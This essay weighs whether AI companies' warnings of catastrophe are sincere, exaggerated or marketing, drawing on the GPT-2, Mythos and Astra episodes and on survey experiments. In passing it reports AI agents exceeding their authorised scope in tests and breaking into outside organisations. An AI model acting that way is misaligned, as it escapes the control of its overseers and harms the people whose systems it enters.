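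The Israeli company Faception claims that its software can tell from a picture of someone's face whether they are a terrorist. A campaigner who objects that such software would give the police frightening powers has conceded that it works. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) argues that criti-hype can get in the way of regulating products like this, and that campaigners should start from the fact that no such software can work. When an early draft of the European Union's AI law required only that people be told about emotion-recognition software, critics objected that this risked legitimising a practice with almost no scientific basis.

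Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied Vinsel's idea to warnings of AI catastrophe. The idea fits some coverage of GPT-2 well. A reporter who warned of an unstoppable flood of fake news based on the unicorn story had taken OpenAI's best sample at face value.

The charge of criti-hype is that critics spread a seller's exaggerated claims. Those critics may earn nothing from the product, so the charge explains little about why a company issues warnings. It also applies only when the seller's claim is exaggerated, which someone has to check each time. A claim that software can identify terrorists from their faces is exaggerated, but programs can break into computers, and people can test whether a given program does.

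### From regulatory capture to "scare, hype, release"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, made a more specific accusation on 14 October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes his claim that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry or company gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state laws that was harming start-ups.

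He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Amodei rejected the accusation and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

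The dispute over Mythos brought back the older accusation. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model on *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast Core Memory. Neowin reported his remark under the headline *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

Gary Marcus went further in June, when Anthropic released a model of the same class with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he wrote that the world had panicked and Anthropic's valuation had risen, and that two months later anyone who could pay could use the supposedly dangerous model. He pointed out that some of the people who wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 post, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, now ran Anthropic. He thought they had been repeating the same "scare, hype, release" routine for seven years.

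### Whether the warnings exaggerate

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as a claim about a system's abilities that isn't supported by sound, reproducible experiments or rigorous theory. Under this definition, a claim can be hype and still turn out to be true. Anthropic's statement in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws was hype in this sense, because outsiders could check only a fraction of them. AISI's report on the 32-step simulated attack was much better supported, because AISI published the number of attempts and described what the network lacked.

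The critics who called GPT-2 nothing special were wrong about its performance. Zelikman compared language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, the previous best score was 99. GPT-2 scored 8.6, and people score between 1 and 2. The improvement was much smaller on a test that used Wikipedia articles, where GPT-2 scored 17.48, compared with 18.3 for a model trained specifically on those articles.

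Sceptics can also get the evidence wrong. Zhang first judged GPT-2's unselected writing from the wrong page of samples. After Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's lead author, pointed this out, Zhang corrected the article to acknowledge that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the showcase stories.

In 2019, the claim that a model that wrote well would cause widespread harm lacked support. OpenAI was tentative about this claim and much of the press was not, so anyone who calls the warning marketing needs to check whether OpenAI or the press exaggerated. Marcus calls OpenAI's announcement the "GPT-2 is too dangerous to release blog post", but that phrase came from the newspapers.

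Marcus's argument about the June release is also weaker than it looks. A company doesn't contradict itself by saying that a model is dangerous without safeguards and then selling it with them. Anthropic maintained its warning in June, writing that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Marcus's conclusion would follow if the safeguards did very little, but he offered no test of them. His suspicion is still reasonable, because two months is a short time to make a dangerous product safe. Either Anthropic had good safeguards nearly ready in April, or the danger was smaller than people had thought, or the release was hasty.

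Some critics of the AI industry think the whole argument about hype misses what matters, since a product can be oversold and still do a great deal of damage. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer object to dismissing talk of AI doom as advertising. They consider this "dangerously inadequate" for understanding a technology that they think is already causing people to lose jobs and visas.

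### What the companies gain

Warnings clearly bring attention, but it is harder to show that they bring money. Marcus implies that the Mythos announcement raised Anthropic's valuation. But before the announcement, the company's annualised revenue had risen from about $9 billion to $30 billion in roughly three months, so investors would have had good reason to value it more highly even if it had said nothing about danger.

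Restricting access to a model can raise demand for it. A bank that hears that its competitors have a model it can't buy may become keener to get it, and may pay more when it goes on sale. The restriction also loses the company sales, which seems to count against the idea that it was a sales technique, but the loss is small if the product isn't ready or the company lacks the computers to serve everyone. Outsiders would need Anthropic's sales records and original release plans to estimate the net effect.

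Sacks's accusation concerns a different gain. Large companies can benefit from safety rules that also bind them if the rules hurt smaller competitors more. If a law cost every developer $2 million a year, a company with billions in revenue could easily pay, but a start-up that had raised $5 million might have to close. However, California's SB 53, an AI transparency law that Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would be a poor way to crush start-ups.

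Anthropic's modest demands have also drawn criticism from the other side. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Shakeel Hashim discusses an essay in which Amodei warned of bioterrorism, authoritarian takeovers and AI beyond human control, all possibly within a year or two. For the risk of losing control, Amodei proposed starting with transparency laws and adding stricter rules once there was more evidence. Hashim objects that California took nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a transparency law, so if Amodei is right about the danger, there isn't time to proceed this way.

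Hashim thinks the mismatch makes the warnings easy to dismiss as the work of a chief executive trying to shape regulation. But light rules do little to keep competitors out, so the mismatch also weakens the charge of regulatory capture. It fits better with a sincere belief distorted by self-interest. Someone in Amodei's position might fear a catastrophe and still come to believe that the right first response is one his company can easily afford.

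### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

Companies might also gain if talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from the harm their products do now. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial. Other critics added that the distraction benefited technology companies.

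*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening passages in the manner of the New York Times to keep the style constant. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

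Reading about AI catastrophes made people think AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, which came closest to showing such a distraction, the catastrophe group rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance after correction for the large number of comparisons. In the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, the catastrophe group rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes.

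This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about present harms. It doesn't settle whether such headlines distract institutions. A reader can worry about both kinds of harm, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and discussing extinction leaves less of it for biased hiring software. The experiments also measured opinions immediately after people read a handful of headlines, whereas the critics were worried about years of coverage.

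Talk of catastrophe may not rouse the public effectively. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, while warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. Some of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have an interest in which messages succeed. If their finding is right, a company that wanted to frighten ordinary people would do better to talk about unemployment. But companies may care more about investors, large customers and governments, and neither study tested messages on those groups.

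### Whether the gain explains the warnings

A company's actions are better evidence of its motives than its statements if an insincere company would have been unlikely to act the same way. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is weak evidence of its motives, because the company had no language model on sale and lost little by waiting.

The actions of 2026 were more expensive. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It is hard to see this as advertising, because customers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions, even if they may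 be impressed by one that is dangerously good at hacking.

These decisions are strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI privately saw no danger at all, but weaker evidence that it was acting out of concern for the public. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company, and an executive who cared only about lawsuits might have ordered the same pause. The pause was also temporary, as Epoch AI has since tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

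Embarrassing disclosures need to be weighed with similar care. Anthropic's disclosure in July that its models had broken into three organisations made the company look careless. OpenAI deserves less credit for admitting its part in the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

Many people with no model to sell have also issued warnings, including Howard. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers published the year before GPT-2 appeared. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Researchers may like to think their field is important, but they weren't promoting ChatGPT or Claude, which didn't exist yet. The survey shows that the fear came before the products, though companies may still express it when they shouldn't.

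There is also evidence that companies weaken safety commitments that threaten their competitive position. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An honest company could defend this change, since pausing alone might let a less careful rival take the lead. But the old pledge was evidence of sincerity because keeping it might have required a large sacrifice, and Anthropic dropped it as competition grew. The company did suspend some of its riskier training for several weeks that August, so it hadn't given up pausing altogether.

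Companies also seem more willing to call their models dangerous in their own announcements than in response to accusations. Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their safeguards in 2025 in case their models could help novices make weapons. Yet both dismissed biological advice that had alarmed scientists, saying it was public information, and OpenAI said the same of ChatGPT's answers to the Las Vegas bomber. These statements can all be true, because they concern different models and different questions. But if a company stresses danger when that makes its models look powerful and plays it down when the company could be blamed, its interests appear to affect what it says.

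The accusers also have interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Altman's company competes with Anthropic for customers. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that in September, five months after Altman's remark about fear-based marketing, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Altman can't consistently treat a competitor's restricted access as marketing and OpenAI's as responsible, though he may still be right about Anthropic, since both companies might have had mixed motives.

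The evidence available in late 2026 counts most strongly against the claim that the companies deliberately deceived people about whether the danger exists. It is much less useful for determining whether commercial interest distorted their sincere beliefs or those beliefs simply happened to be profitable. The dropped pledge and the companies' shifting emphasis give some reason to suspect distortion.

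### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

Exaggeration is the easiest premise to test, because the test doesn't depend on knowing anyone's motives. Anthropic could let an independent laboratory check a random sample of the flaws it says its model has found, in confidence if programmers have not yet fixed them. If one in ten reports was false, a sample of 200 would measure that rate to within about four percentage points. The laboratory would then publish the rate, along with how many known flaws the model had missed. Testers could likewise report how often they got past the model's safeguards and how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work.

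Such tests would show whether a warning was accurate but not why the company gave it. The table lists what outsiders might expect to find if each explanation were true.

| Evidence | Deliberate deception | Sincere belief bent by interest | Sincere belief that happens to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal messages | Staff describe the danger as smaller than the public warnings do | Staff broadly agree with the public warnings | Staff broadly agree with the public warnings |
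| Errors in past warnings | Mostly in the profitable direction | Mostly in the profitable direction | No consistent link with profit |
| Dangers that would hurt sales | The company hides them | The company is slow to recognise them | The company reports them as readily as other dangers |
| An outside test contradicts a warning | The company repeats the warning anyway | The company finds reasons to doubt the test | The company corrects the warning |

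A company's record of errors would be especially useful. If it made eight independent mistakes about its models' dangers, and mistakes in either direction were equally likely, the chance that all eight were overstatements would be $0.5^8$, or about 0.4%. But a one-sided record could have an innocent cause, because a cautious tester may prefer several false alarms to one missed danger.

A fairer comparison would separate dangers that make a model sound powerful, such as hacking, from those that make it sound defective, such as encouraging a suicidal teenager. A cautious company should overstate both. If a company overstates the danger of hacking but understates the danger to its own users, commercial interest is a better explanation than caution. Nobody appears to have compiled such a record for any leading developer.

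Only internal documents could show directly that a company had lied. Companies rarely publish those by choice, but lawsuits sometimes force them to. California's case against OpenAI could reveal what its staff believed about their models when the company was describing the risks to the public.
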